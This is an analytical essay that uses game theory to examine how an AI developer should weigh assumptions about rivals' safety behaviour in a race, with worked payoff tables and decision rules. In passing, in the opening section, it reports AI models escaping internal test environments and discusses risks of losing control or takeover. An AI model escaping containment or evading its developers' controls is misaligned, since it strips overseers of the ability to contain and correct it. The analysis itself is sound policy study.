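# How an AI developer should decide what to assume about its rivals' safety behaviour

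## The decision and what the developer does not know

Companies that build advanced AI models compete with one another, and each has to decide how much safety work to finish before it releases or uses a new model. A developer may have a strong model nearly ready, months of safety work left, and rivals whose conduct it cannot see. It can hold back and complete all the safety work, which is slower, or cut corners and skip some of that work to move faster. How well either choice turns out depends partly on what its rivals choose, so it has to make an assumption about them.

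*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) began the formal modelling of AI races. In its model, teams skimp on safety precautions to finish first. Companies now write assumptions about their rivals into their own safety policies.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, made the choice publicly on 30 November 2026, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a six-week delay to its latest model. The delay would be longer if the company was not satisfied with its safety and security progress by January. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, explains why the company wanted the time. Anthropic had found that its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect attempts to use a model for harm, fell short of the standard it wants for more capable models. It had also restricted its own staff's use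 of a frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

A developer in more of a hurry could have skipped any of this. It could test for two weeks instead of eight, or release the model with classifiers it knows to be weak. It could cut back on security, which makes it easier for thieves to copy the model or for the model to escape the systems meant to contain it. Johnson notes that over the summer several companies, including Anthropic, found that their models had escaped internal test environments. The developer could also publish its safety report, which sets out the model's test results and risks, weeks after the release or not at all. Competitors will notice if the report is missing, but they have no easy way to tell that the testing was short.

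Rivals' conduct matters even to a developer whose own safety work is worth doing anyway. A developer that waits six weeks loses little ground if everyone waits and perhaps a great deal if nobody else does. Rivals' conduct also changes how much safety the six weeks add. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a study from the research organisation RAND, models two countries that each choose between a "Baseline" and an "Accelerated" course without seeing the other's choice. Once either country accelerates, both bear the extra risk, so a country that holds back alone loses ground and gets no protection. The same reasoning applies to companies to the extent that a disaster at one would hurt the rest.

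The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* retells an old example of the same pattern, about soldiers in a line of battle. The more a soldier fears that the battle will be lost, the more reason he has to run. But a soldier who believes the others will win without him also has less reason to stay and fight. A developer can likewise persuade itself to skip safety work, either because it expects its rivals to neglect safety or because it relies on them to do the work.

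### What rivals want, how close they are, and what they are doing

A developer may not know what its rivals want, how close they are to a comparable model, or what they are actually doing about safety. People often treat these as one problem, but they have different remedies.

What rivals want is hard to tell from outside. In game theory, a player's payoff is a number for how good an outcome is by that player's own standards. It can reflect profit, reputation or concern for humanity, so a high payoff from winning does not prove greed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called for slower gains in AI capability and warned that a commercially driven race to the bottom can make the risks worse. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf replied that Amodei's company, Anthropic, was winning the race at the time and preparing to sell shares to the public. A competitor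 would struggle to work out Anthropic's payoffs from Amodei's essay, because a company that fears disaster would call for a slowdown, but so might a company that is ahead and wants to stay there, and one company can have both motives.

The same uncertainty applies to states. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) doubt that China is racing to superintelligence. They argue that China does not obviously talk or behave in public as if it were, and that much of the talk of a race comes from American sources with a stake in it. If they are right, a policy that assumes China wants to win starts from the wrong payoffs. A developer should handle this uncertainty by listing the types of rival it might face, each with its own payoffs, and working out what each type would do.

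How close the rivals are depends on their capabilities. A six-week delay would not let a competitor a year behind overtake the developer, but it might let one a month behind do so. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI, unlike planes or missiles, is hard to count, and that current assessments of what it can do are imprecise and often wrong. A developer can know that a rival wants to overtake it without knowing whether the rival can. Rivals' capabilities matter when the developer estimates how much it would gain by speeding up. They also matter when testing the race models, because in some of them the danger depends on how much the teams know about each other's progress.

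That leaves actions. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that whether humans lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it and on whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. A competitor can observe very little of this directly. For example, an outsider would have had trouble detecting Anthropic's limit on its own employees' use of a model before Amodei described it. Some actions do become public. According to the Otago Daily Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026), OpenAI dropped a release in late September. This is evidence that OpenAI held back in one case, but it doesn't show how long OpenAI tests the models it does release. To learn more, a developer has to weigh public reports, incidents and outside evaluations. If these don't give it a usable probability, it needs a decision rule that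 doesn't require one.

A rival's behaviour may be a poor guide to what it wants. Rendall and colleagues say that fear of somebody else gaining a decisive lead could drive otherwise responsible actors to cut corners. A company that would much prefer a careful industry may be careless today because it expects everyone else to be. From outside, it would look the same as a company that never cared about safety, but the two would respond quite differently to reassurance.

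Abraham and colleagues set most of this uncertainty aside. Their two countries have the same information and the same view of the benefits and risks, so each is uncertain only about the other's choice. They list private information and differing perceptions among the things a fuller model would have to include. The simplification is still a good starting point because it shows how much knowing a rival's action would help a developer that had no other uncertainty.

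### Best responses and two different games

One developer faces one rival, and each either holds back or cuts corners. The table gives the developer's payoff in each of the four cases. The letters are the usual ones and stand for reward, sucker's payoff, temptation and punishment.

| | Rival holds back | Rival cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer holds back** | R | S |
| **Developer cuts corners** | T | P |

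A player's best response is the action with the highest expected payoff, given what it believes the rival will do. If the developer is certain of the rival's action, it can find its best response by comparing the two entries in the column for that action. An action is dominant if it has the higher payoff in both columns, and so is better whatever the rival does. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's choice is a best response to the other's, so neither gains by changing its choice alone.

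The developer's best choice depends on the order of the four payoffs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) defines the prisoner's dilemma by the ordering T > R > P > S. Suppose these payoffs are 4, 3, 2 and 1. If the rival holds back, the developer gets 3 by holding back and 4 by cutting corners. If the rival cuts corners, the developer gets 1 by holding back and 2 by cutting corners. Cutting corners is therefore the dominant strategy. A rival with the same payoffs reasons the same way, so both end up with 2, although both would have got 3 if they had both held back. Mutual corner-cutting is still the only Nash equilibrium, because whoever held back alone would drop from 2 to 1.

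The stag hunt changes only the top of the ordering, putting R first, T and P below it in either order, and S last. The name comes from Rousseau's story about hunters who can catch a deer together or a hare alone. The encyclopedia's example sets R at 4, T and P at 3, and S at 0. The developer then does better to match its rival, holding back if the rival holds back (4 against 3) and cutting corners if the rival cuts corners (3 against 0). No action is dominant, and there are two Nash equilibria, one with both players careful and one with both careless. Both players prefer the careful one, but to reach it each still has to believe that the other will be careful.

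Players cannot tell which game they are in from the available actions alone. Skyrms (2009) illustrates this in *Evolution and the Social Contract* with two men in a rowboat and a hot dinner across the lake. If they sit one behind the other, each with a pair of oars, each prefers to row whatever the other does, and cooperation is easy. If they sit side by side with one oar each, a man who rows alone sends the boat in circles, and they are in a stag hunt. In both cases each man chooses whether to row, but the payoffs differ.

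In a prisoner's dilemma, according to the encyclopedia, an AI developer can choose based on its own payoffs alone, without knowing its rival's. Better intelligence about rivals would not help with this choice, at least as long as the developer's action does not influence theirs. In a stag hunt, the choice can depend entirely on what the developer believes about its rivals. So its assumptions about them matter in practice only if the payoffs allow those assumptions to change its choice. Abraham and colleagues find that both cases are possible in their model. The race is a prisoner's dilemma when the expected gain from accelerating alone exceeds the shared loss from the added risk, and a coordination game with the structure of a stag hunt when the gain is smaller than that loss.

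A rival's payoffs can still matter to a developer in the stag hunt position. Suppose the developer knows that cutting corners is the rival's dominant strategy. The developer should then expect the rival to cut corners, and its own best response is to do the same, even though it would have been careful with a rival whose payoffs were like its own.

Both orderings place P above S, so in either game a developer that is certain its rival will cut corners does best to cut corners too. But the assumption that P is higher than S could be false. Abraham and colleagues assume the same harm from disaster whether one country accelerates or both do, and they say that the game would change if a second accelerating country made catastrophe more likely. If the increase were big enough, S would rise above P, and holding back would be the best response even to a careless rival.

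### Forecasts and precautions

In a meeting, a forecast about rivals can sound like a precaution against them. "They will probably cut corners" is a forecast, and the developer should revise it as evidence comes in. "Plan as if they will cut corners" is a precaution that a developer can adopt even if it thinks its rivals will most likely behave well, because the consequences of being wrong would be too serious.

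Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, draws a similar distinction. A hare is worth 3 to a hunter whatever the other hunter does, a stag hunted together is worth 4, and a stag hunted alone is worth nothing. A pessimist, who always expects the worst, hunts hare. A cautious player, who thinks the other hunter is equally likely to hunt stag or hare, also hunts hare, because an even chance of 4 or 0 is worth 2 on average, which is less than 3. The two attitudes lead to the same action here, so they are easy to confuse. If a hare is worth only 1, the cautious player hunts stag, because 2 is more than 1. The pessimist still hunts hare, because hunting stag could yield 0 and hunting hare always yields 1.

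In either of the two games above, a developer that assumes the worst about its rivals has a reason to do *less* safety work. Calling this assumption a precaution can mislead, because assuming the worst usually makes people safer, as when an engineer who assumes an overloaded lorry builds a stronger bridge. The developer guards against being left behind, but may make the disaster that everyone fears more likely. The encyclopedia's entry on the prisoner's dilemma raises a related doubt about worst-case reasoning, which makes most sense when one side's gain is the other's loss, so that a rational opponent is trying to hold one's score down. In a stag hunt, the other player may be happy to see one do well. AI companies compete hard for customers, but it is difficult to see what any of them would gain from a rival's catastrophe if the damage spread to everyone.

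"Plan as if they will" also leaves open what the plan should be. A company that expects careless competitors to release dangerous models could shorten its own tests to keep up, or it could keep its tests as they are and prepare for the consequences, for instance by strengthening its defences against attackers who use those models.

Precautions also tend to become forecasts. A company plans for careless rivals just in case, repeats the assumption in strategy papers for a year, and comes to treat it as a finding. Rendall and colleagues see a similar danger between states, where talk of a race could push China into one it had not joined. A developer can guard against this by recording whether each assumption is a precaution or a forecast. If it is a forecast, the developer should be able to give it a rough probability, and then needs to know how high that probability would have to be before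 holding back became the better choice.

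## Setting out the payoffs and finding how much confidence is needed

Once a developer has put numbers on the four outcomes, it can work out how confident it needs to be in its rivals. Abraham and colleagues offer a simple way to do this in their model of two countries racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can substitute for human cognition on most or all economically or militarily relevant tasks.

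### RAND's one-shot game

In the simplest version of the game, each player chooses once whether to cut corners, and exactly one of them builds AGI. The winner gets a payoff of A, and the loser gets B, which covers what it can earn by adopting the winner's technology. For a company, A might include new markets and influence over technical standards, and B might include the profits of a follower. If both players make the same choice, each wins half the time. If only one cuts corners, the careful one wins with probability x, which is below one half. If either player cuts corners, both lose c, the disaster cost.

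Multiplying each payoff by its probability gives the developer's expected payoff in each case:

| | Rival holds back | Rival cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer holds back** | 0.5A + 0.5B | xA + (1 − x)B − c |
| **Developer cuts corners** | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 0.5A + 0.5B − c |

The table is easier to read after one substitution. Let g = (0.5 − x)(A − B). This is the speed gain, the expected payoff that a developer gains in the race by cutting corners, before counting any disaster. The first bracket is how much cutting corners raises its chance of winning, and the second is how much better winning is than losing. The chance rises by the same amount whatever the rival does: from 0.5 to 1 − x against a careful rival, and from x to 0.5 against a careless one. If M stands for the average of A and B, the table becomes:

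| | Rival holds back | Rival cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer holds back** | M | M − g − c |
| **Developer cuts corners** | M + g − c | M − c |

A developer that cuts corners gains g. If its rival is careless, it loses nothing more by doing so, because the rival has already brought on the loss of c. If its rival is careful, cutting corners brings on that loss. So if g is greater than c, cutting corners is the better choice whatever the rival does, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If g is less than c, the game is a stag hunt.

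### The belief threshold

Abraham and colleagues stop at the two kinds of game. They don't calculate how confident a player in the stag hunt has to be before it should hold back, but the number follows from their table. Let q be the probability that no relevant rival cuts corners. The expected payoffs are then:

- holding back: qM + (1 − q)(M − g − c)
- cutting corners: q(M + g − c) + (1 − q)(M − c)

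Subtracting the second from the first leaves qc − g, so the developer should hold back if q is greater than the belief threshold, g/c.

Cutting corners gains the developer g whatever its rivals do. Holding back prevents a disaster only if nobody else causes one, which has probability q. The developer is therefore comparing a certain gain of g with a probability q of avoiding the loss c.

M has dropped out, so the general level of the payoffs makes no difference. Expecting to grow rich whether it comes first or second gives a developer no reason to hurry. The gap between the payoffs for first and second place does matter, as does how far cutting corners shifts the odds.

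If A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, then M is 6 and g is 0.25 × 8 = 2. The table shows what happens with these values at three levels of disaster cost.

| Disaster cost c | Both hold back | Developer alone holds back | Developer alone cuts corners | Both cut corners | Game | Belief threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 3 | 7 | 5 | Prisoner's dilemma | None: cut corners at any q |
| 3 | 6 | 1 | 5 | 3 | Stag hunt | 2/3 |
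| 6 | 6 | −2 | 2 | 0 | Stag hunt | 1/3 |

Suppose c is 3 and the developer is 60 per cent sure that its rival will be careful. Holding back is worth 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 1 = 4.0, and cutting corners is worth 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 3 = 4.2, so it should cut corners. At 75 per cent, holding back is worth 4.75 and cutting corners 4.5, so it should hold back. A developer can therefore think its rival will probably be careful and still not be confident enough to hold back.

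The expected loss from a disaster, c, is the probability of the disaster multiplied by the loss it would cause. A 10 per cent chance of losing 30 gives a c of 3, as does a 30 per cent chance of losing 10. Doubling either the probability or the loss doubles c and halves the threshold, so a developer may learn more from a better estimate of the danger than from a better estimate of its rivals' behaviour.

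The values of g and c should also be specific to the shortcut the developer is considering. Suppose that skipping one round of tests would raise its chance of beating a careful rival only from 50 to 55 per cent. Then x is 0.45 and g falls to 0.05 × 8 = 0.4. If skipping the tests has a disaster cost of 1, which produced a prisoner's dilemma in the table, the game is now a stag hunt with a threshold of 40 per cent. Large payoffs for winning don't justify every shortcut, because some shortcuts hardly affect who wins.

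With several rivals, q can be lower than it feels. It is the probability that *none* of them cuts corners, and one careless rival is enough to spoil it. If each of three rivals is 90 per cent likely to hold back, and their choices are independent, q is about 73 per cent, which clears the two-thirds threshold. With four such rivals it is 66 per cent, which just misses. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 count of 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Most of these are probably too far behind to matter, so a developer has to decide which rivals are relevant before it multiplies anything. (A larger field would change g as well, which a two-player table can't capture.)

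### When a second careless developer adds to the danger

The rule so far uses Abraham and colleagues' assumption that a second careless developer does no further harm. That assumption is often doubtful, because a second badly secured model gives thieves another target, and a second poorly tested model can fail in ways the first does not.

Let d be the added risk, meaning the further expected loss if a developer cuts corners when a rival is already doing so. Only the bottom right cell of the table changes, from M − c to M − c − d. Repeating the subtraction shows that the developer should now hold back if qc + (1 − q)d is greater than g. Restraint avoids an expected loss of c if the rivals are careful, and now also avoids a loss of d if they are careless.

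Even a small d can matter a lot. In the example, an added risk of d = 1 lowers the threshold from two-thirds to one-half when c = 3, and from one-third to one-fifth when c = 6. If both d and c exceed g, the developer should hold back whatever it believes about its rivals.

In another case, d exceeds g but c does not. Suppose g is still 2, but c is 1 and d is 3 because the world can withstand one careless developer but not two. Holding back is then the better choice only if q is *below* one-half. Each developer would like to be the only careless one, so evidence that its rivals are careful gives it a reason to be less careful. Game theorists call this chicken. Abraham and colleagues think chicken is implausible for AGI, but they hold the harm from a disaster fixed, and a large enough d would produce it.

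Restraint can also help against a careless rival if the careful developer might still win. Abraham and colleagues subtract c even if the careful developer wins, but *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the danger depends only on how safely the winner worked. Under that assumption, a careful developer facing a careless rival in the running example has a 25 per cent chance of winning and averting the disaster. But a developer that cuts corners alone now causes less expected harm, because its careful rival might win instead. The first effect favours restraint and the second favours cutting corners, so the threshold can move either way. It rises from two-thirds to five-sixths for a disaster costing 3, and falls from one-third to one-sixth for one costing 6.

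In Roussel and colleagues' own model, two states either race towards superintelligence or pause to make their work as safe as possible. If a racing state wins, the risk of catastrophe is 15 per cent, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. The harm from a catastrophe is measured as a multiple of the value of winning safely. When two equally capable states compete in a winner-takes-all race with little uncertainty about the technology, each races whatever the other does if the harm is below about 1.6. Between 1.6 and about 8.9, each pauses if the other pauses, a situation the paper calls "Trust". Above 8.9, each pauses even if the other races. Doubling the uncertainty about the technology lowers the two thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, because racing is then less likely to decide who wins.

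Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find the same three zones in a quite different model. Two companies choose at every moment how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed rate. The danger grows with how far the more capable AI model exceeds what safety research can handle. At low risk, constant racing is an equilibrium and lasting restraint is not. At medium risk, both are equilibria. At high risk, constant racing is no longer an equilibrium, because the leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

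The penalty for misplaced trust can be small, even when racing would have been the better choice. In one of their middling cases, a leader that slows down against a rival that always races gets 0.3396 per unit of its starting profit, about 1.5 per cent less than the 0.3448 it would have got by racing from the start.

### Is the AI race a prisoner's dilemma?

Many people who write about AI policy assume that racing is the better choice whatever the other side does. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, calls the hope of a safety treaty between the United States and China "fanciful" in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He argues that any government that understood AI well enough to fear it would also understand that being months behind could mean being behind for good. He also argues that an agreement wouldn't last in a tight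 race, because either side could easily break out of it. Roussel and colleagues quote a similar argument from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, which warned that a unilateral moratorium would give China an enormous advantage.

Aschenbrenner doesn't set out payoffs, and he combines two motives that the table separates. He says that the incentive to race ahead is too great, and so is the fear that others will act on it. If the incentive alone is enough to make a developer race, g exceeds c and the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and reassurance doesn't reduce that incentive. If developers race because of the fear, the game may be a stag hunt in which q is too low, and reassurance can help.

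*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a reply posted in August 2026 by someone who teaches philosophy, disputes the claim. It mainly responds to the commentator Hunter Ash, who had argued that deterrence fails unless the probability of doom is "well north of 50%".

The reply sets up a game in which each side either builds superintelligence or doesn't. If nobody builds it, both get 0. If somebody does, there is a probability p that the winner loses control, in which case everybody gets D, a large negative number. Otherwise the winner gets W and the loser gets −W. A side that builds alone is sure to win the race, and if both build, each has an even chance. One side's expected payoffs are then:

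- neither builds: 0
- it builds alone: (1 − p)W − p|D|
- the other side builds alone: −(1 − p)W − p|D|
- both build: −p|D|

This is RAND's table again, with M equal to 0. The speed gain g is (1 − p)W, the value of winning multiplied by the chance that the winner stays in control. The disaster cost c is p|D|. The game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt when g equals c, at p = W/(W + |D|). That is 10 per cent if disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1 per cent if it is 99 times as bad. Ash's figure of 50 per cent would be right only for someone who thought disaster exactly as bad as winning is good.

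The reply is correct so far, and it shows that "everyone would race anyway" is a claim about values and probabilities that people need to defend with numbers. But the switch point only marks where mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium. A side that is unsure of the other still needs the belief threshold g/c to judge whether restraint is wise, and here that threshold equals (1 − p)W divided by p|D|.

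| Chance that the winner loses control | Confidence needed if disaster is 9 times as bad as winning is good | Confidence needed if it is 99 times as bad |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None is enough | Certainty |
| 5% | None is enough | 19% |
| 10% | Certainty | 9% |
| 15% | 63% | 6% |
| 20% | 44% | 4% |

The reply points out that Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the probability of an AI takeover at 10 per cent or more, and infers that an agreement should be feasible by their own estimates. On the nine-to-one valuation, somebody who put the risk at exactly 10 per cent would be indifferent even if they were certain the other side would cooperate. For somebody who put it at 20 per cent, somewhat less than 50 per cent confidence would be enough. Small disagreements about the risk therefore greatly change how much trust is needed near the switch point, but they matter little once disaster is either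 likely enough or bad enough.

The reply also says that the badness of losing never turns its stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. This is true, because a side can't lose if its rival refrains from building. But fear of losing raises the confidence needed. If p is 20 per cent and the payoffs are 1 for winning, −9 for disaster and −3 for losing to a rival, the threshold rises from 44 to 62 per cent.

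For a developer deciding how much safety work to do, losing matters even more. In the reply's game, restraint means nobody builds the technology, but in RAND's game, careful players still race, only more slowly, and one of them still comes second. If B in the running example were −10 instead of 2, g would rise from 2 to 5, and the game with c = 3 would become a prisoner's dilemma. Abraham and colleagues require B to be positive, but the algebra also works for negative values. The argument that losing can't change the game applies better to a ban on building superintelligence than to a company's choice about testing.

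Some of the disagreement may arise because people have different choices in mind. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark that uses game theory to examine AI safety risks, treats capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. A developer faces both at once. Skipping safety tests to win a market looks more like a prisoner's dilemma, while adopting a shared security standard that takes little time looks more like a stag hunt.

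### Two answers to the stag hunt view

Even if the AI race is a stag hunt, a player may have good reason to doubt that the others will comply. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes Ash, who says that compliance with a treaty would be nearly impossible to enforce and worries that a team could build superintelligence in secret. It accepts much of this. It says that two sides that are sure of each other don't strictly need enforcement in a stag hunt, but "the hard part is verification and assurance."

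Fudenberg and Koh show how secrecy can undermine restraint. They assume that a company's progress becomes visible only when it deploys a model, after a fixed delay. A company that breaks an understanding to hold back can then race unseen and build a lead before anyone responds, and a longer delay allows a bigger lead. If the risk is moderate and never becomes very high, restraint survives only when the delay is short enough, but if the risk is high, restraint can survive any delay. Outside evaluators who track a company's unreleased models would shorten the delay and make restraint easier to sustain.

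Doubt about whether rivals will comply doesn't restore the prisoner's dilemma, but it can still justify the same action. A developer that is 50 per cent confident of compliance (q = 0.5) should cut corners when the disaster cost, c, is 3, but not when it is 6. People who say that compliance is too uncertain should therefore give rough figures for both q and c.

The other answer is that some people value winning very highly. A commenter on the reply suggests that, for someone who expects superintelligence to bring enormous benefits, winning could be at least as good as disaster would be bad. The commenter adds that building it quickly could determine whether an individual decision-maker dies of old age or lives more or less for ever. The reply's author concedes that heads of AI companies might think this way, though probably not many government officials. If winning were three times as good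 as disaster is bad, the game would become a stag hunt only if the chance of disaster reached 75 per cent.

This answer is weak because it compares building superintelligence with never building it. A developer that holds back for six weeks or six months only delays these benefits, so the hope of a longer life is a much better argument against a permanent ban than against finishing the safety tests. Someone who expects a rival's AI to cure ageing too also has less to lose by coming second, which lowers g.

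RAND's table leaves out the value that speed can have in itself. In that table, two players that both cut corners have the same odds as two careful ones and gain nothing from getting AGI sooner. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a race in which they do gain. Leaving disaster aside, two unsafe players each get 2 per round, and two safe players each get 1. Over the whole race, two players who are always safe can expect 59 each, and two who are always unsafe can each expect 68 multiplied by their chance of escaping disaster. Two safe players therefore do better than two unsafe ones only if the chance of disaster exceeds 9/68, or about 13 per cent. Below that, both players prefer that neither is careful, so there is no dilemma.

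Valuing winning highly may also explain less behaviour than it seems to. Rendall and colleagues think officials could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. In the reply's model, an official who races despite a 20 per cent risk might think disaster less than four times as bad as winning is good. But the official might equally think disaster nine times as bad, and race because they put the chance of the rival's restraint at 30 per cent, below the 44 per cent needed to justify restraint. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) goes further with a model in which, once the market is large enough, companies race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them.

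*Against Racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) disputes the inputs instead, arguing that people who favour racing underestimate its risks and overestimate its private benefits. If so, they set c too low and g too high, and both mistakes raise the threshold. The threshold also depends on whose losses c includes. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies care only about their own profits, and the two economists note that restraint would be easier to sustain if companies also counted the harm to society. A company can lose no more than everything it has in a disaster, so a developer that counts only its own losses will demand more confidence in its rivals than the public would want it to.

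A developer can choose how to act without knowing which game it is in. Suppose it thinks a disaster cost of 1 and one of 6 are equally likely, so that the race is as likely to be a prisoner's dilemma as a stag hunt. Because the payoffs are linear in c, the developer can use the average cost, 3.5, and should hold back if q, the chance that its rivals hold back, is above 2/3.5, or 57 per cent. This assumes that its rivals are equally likely to be careful at either cost. If they know more about the danger and take care only when the cost is 6, the developer's expected saving from holding back is half of 6, or 3. That exceeds the speed gain of 2, so it should hold back even though the overall chance that its rivals will do so is only 50 per cent, below the 57 per cent threshold.

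## Choosing a decision rule when the probability is unknown

The belief threshold only helps a developer that can estimate q, the probability that no relevant rival cuts corners. Often nobody at the company can do so with much confidence. One analyst might guess 30 per cent and another 80 from the same few release notes and rumours. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for choosing without a known probability. In an AI race these rules lead to different choices, and maximin, which has the most cautious reputation, leads to the least safety work.

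The running example is enough to compare them. The speed gain g is 2, and for now a second careless developer adds no further risk, so d is 0. The developer's payoffs at two levels of disaster cost are:

| | Rival holds back | Rival cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back, c = 3** | 6 | 1 |
| **Cut corners, c = 3** | 5 | 3 |
| **Hold back, c = 6** | 6 | −2 |
| **Cut corners, c = 6** | 2 | 0 |

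At a disaster cost of 1 the race is a prisoner's dilemma, so the developer has no need of a special rule.

### Maximin and the careless rival

The maximin rule is to choose the action whose worst result is least bad. The statistician Abraham Wald brought it into decision theory. In *Statistical Decision Functions*, Wald (1950) considered an experimenter who must choose a procedure without knowing which probability distribution produces the data. An experimenter who knew how likely each distribution was could minimise the average loss. Wald thought that experimenters usually don't know this, and that it then seemed reasonable to minimise the largest expected loss.

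To apply the rule, the developer finds the lowest payoff for each action and picks the action whose lowest payoff is highest. When c is 6, the lowest payoff is −2 for holding back and 0 for cutting corners, so the developer cuts corners. When c is 3, the lowest payoffs are 1 for holding back and 3 for cutting corners, so it cuts corners again.

Under maximin, making the disaster worse doesn't change the developer's choice. Both actions have their worst result when the rival is careless, and a careless rival causes the loss of c whatever the developer does. The worst payoff is M − g − c for holding back and M − c for cutting corners, where M is the payoff when everyone is careful. The worst payoff for cutting corners is therefore higher by g, however large c is. Suppose M is 6, g is 2, c is 100, and the rival is in fact 99 per cent likely to be careful. Holding back is then worth about 5 on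 average, and cutting corners about −92. A developer that follows maximin still cuts corners, because its worst payoff from doing so is −94, compared with −96 for holding back.

Wald showed that, under general conditions, the minimax choice is also the best choice for someone who believes the "least favorable" probabilities, the ones that leave a decision-maker worst off even when it makes the best choice given those probabilities. In the race, those probabilities make the rival certain to cut corners, so a developer that uses maximin because it doesn't know q acts as if q were zero.

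Added risk can reverse the choice. If c and d are both 3, the payoff when both developers cut corners falls from 3 to 0. The worst results are now 1 for holding back and 0 for cutting corners, so a developer that follows maximin holds back. In general, it holds back when d exceeds g. If c also exceeds g, every rule discussed here leads the developer to hold back. If only d exceeds g, the game is chicken and the rules can still lead to different choices.

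### Why maximin works in zero-sum games

Maximin has a good defence in games where one player's gain is the other's loss. Savage (1972) sets out the argument, which comes from John von Neumann, in *Foundations of Statistics*. Two players each choose a number in secret, at random if they like, and one then pays the other an amount that depends on both numbers. Von Neumann proved that the lowest limit the payer can guarantee on the payment equals the highest payment the receiver can guarantee. The payer knows that the receiver can secure this amount and might get more if the payer slips up, and the receiver knows that the payer can prevent anything higher. Two intelligent players who respect each other's intelligence therefore both have a reason to play safe.

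One of Savage's examples of such a game is "Button, button, who's got the button?" A player who always hides the button in the left hand will soon lose to an observant opponent, while one who picks a hand at random always has an even chance.

Without the possibility of disaster, the AI race in the running example would be a game of this kind. With c at 0, the two developers' payoffs add up to 12 whatever they do, so anything one gains the other loses. Cutting corners is the rival's most profitable action as well as its most damaging one, so the developer is right to expect it and to cut corners too.

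A disaster that hurts both sides breaks this link. When c is 6, two careful developers get 6 each. If the rival alone then cuts corners, the developer drops to −2 and the rival to 2, so the rival would give up 4 to make the developer lose 8. The rival might still do this by mistake, or because it expects the developer to cut corners, but the developer can't assume it will, the way a card player can assume an opponent wants to win.

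*The Mighty Maximin and worst-case analysis*, a web page on the maximin rule, describes Wald's version as an adaptation of von Neumann's, with nature as an antagonist. Savage thought people were mistaken to say that the minimax rule assumes a malevolent nature, and he blamed the mistake partly on confusion about the word "loss". Wald used it to mean negative income, while Savage used it to mean the amount by which a choice falls short of the best one available in the same circumstances. Minimising the largest shortfall is a different rule from maximin, and in the AI race it can lead to the opposite choice.

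### Minimax regret

Savage's rule is now usually known as minimax regret. "Regret" is a technical term for the shortfall. For each kind of rival, the developer calculates it by subtracting an action's payoff from the best payoff available against that rival.

When c is 6 and the rival is careful, the best payoff is 6, so holding back has no regret and cutting corners has a regret of 4. If the rival is careless, the best payoff is 0, so holding back has a regret of 2 and cutting corners has none. The largest regret is 2 for holding back and 4 for cutting corners, so the developer holds back. A disaster that the rival has already caused counts against neither action, because the developer could not have prevented it.

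When c is 3, the largest regrets are 2 for holding back and 1 for cutting corners, so the developer cuts corners. In general, a developer that holds back risks losing g for nothing, and one that cuts corners risks causing a needless net loss of c − g. The developer should therefore hold back if c is more than twice g, which in the example means more than 4.

*Lecture Slides Chapter 10* (2010), from the Dutch technical university TU Delft, recommends the rule to elected decision-makers who may have to justify their choices afterwards, and notes that RAND's policy analysts use it a lot. An AI developer could also have to justify its choices. After a disaster, investigators would want to know whether the company could have prevented it, and a company that had cut corners while its rivals were careful would find that choice hard to defend.

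Savage also allowed people to choose at random between actions. At a disaster cost of 6, a developer that held back with a probability of two-thirds would reduce its largest expected regret from 2 to 1.33. Few companies would want to explain that they had set their testing schedule at random, though. Random choice also wouldn't help a developer that follows maximin, because a careless rival is the worse case for both actions.

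A more serious fault is that an option nobody takes can change the result. Suppose c is 6 and the developer could also leave the race and sell defences against other companies' models. Doing so would be worth 3 if rivals are careless, because customers would need protection, but nothing if rivals are careful.

| | Rival holds back | Rival cuts corners | Largest regret without the new option | Largest regret with it |
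|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 6 | −2 | 2 | 5 |
| **Cut corners** | 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| **Sell defences** | 0 | 3 | | 6 |

The developer now cuts corners, although it has learned nothing about its rivals and rejects the new option. Adding that option raises the best payoff available against a careless rival, which makes holding back look worse. A manager who wants a particular answer could exploit this by adding an option to the list. Comparing the options two at a time would avoid the problem, but such comparisons can be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A.

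### Harsanyi's objection and the problem of invented probabilities

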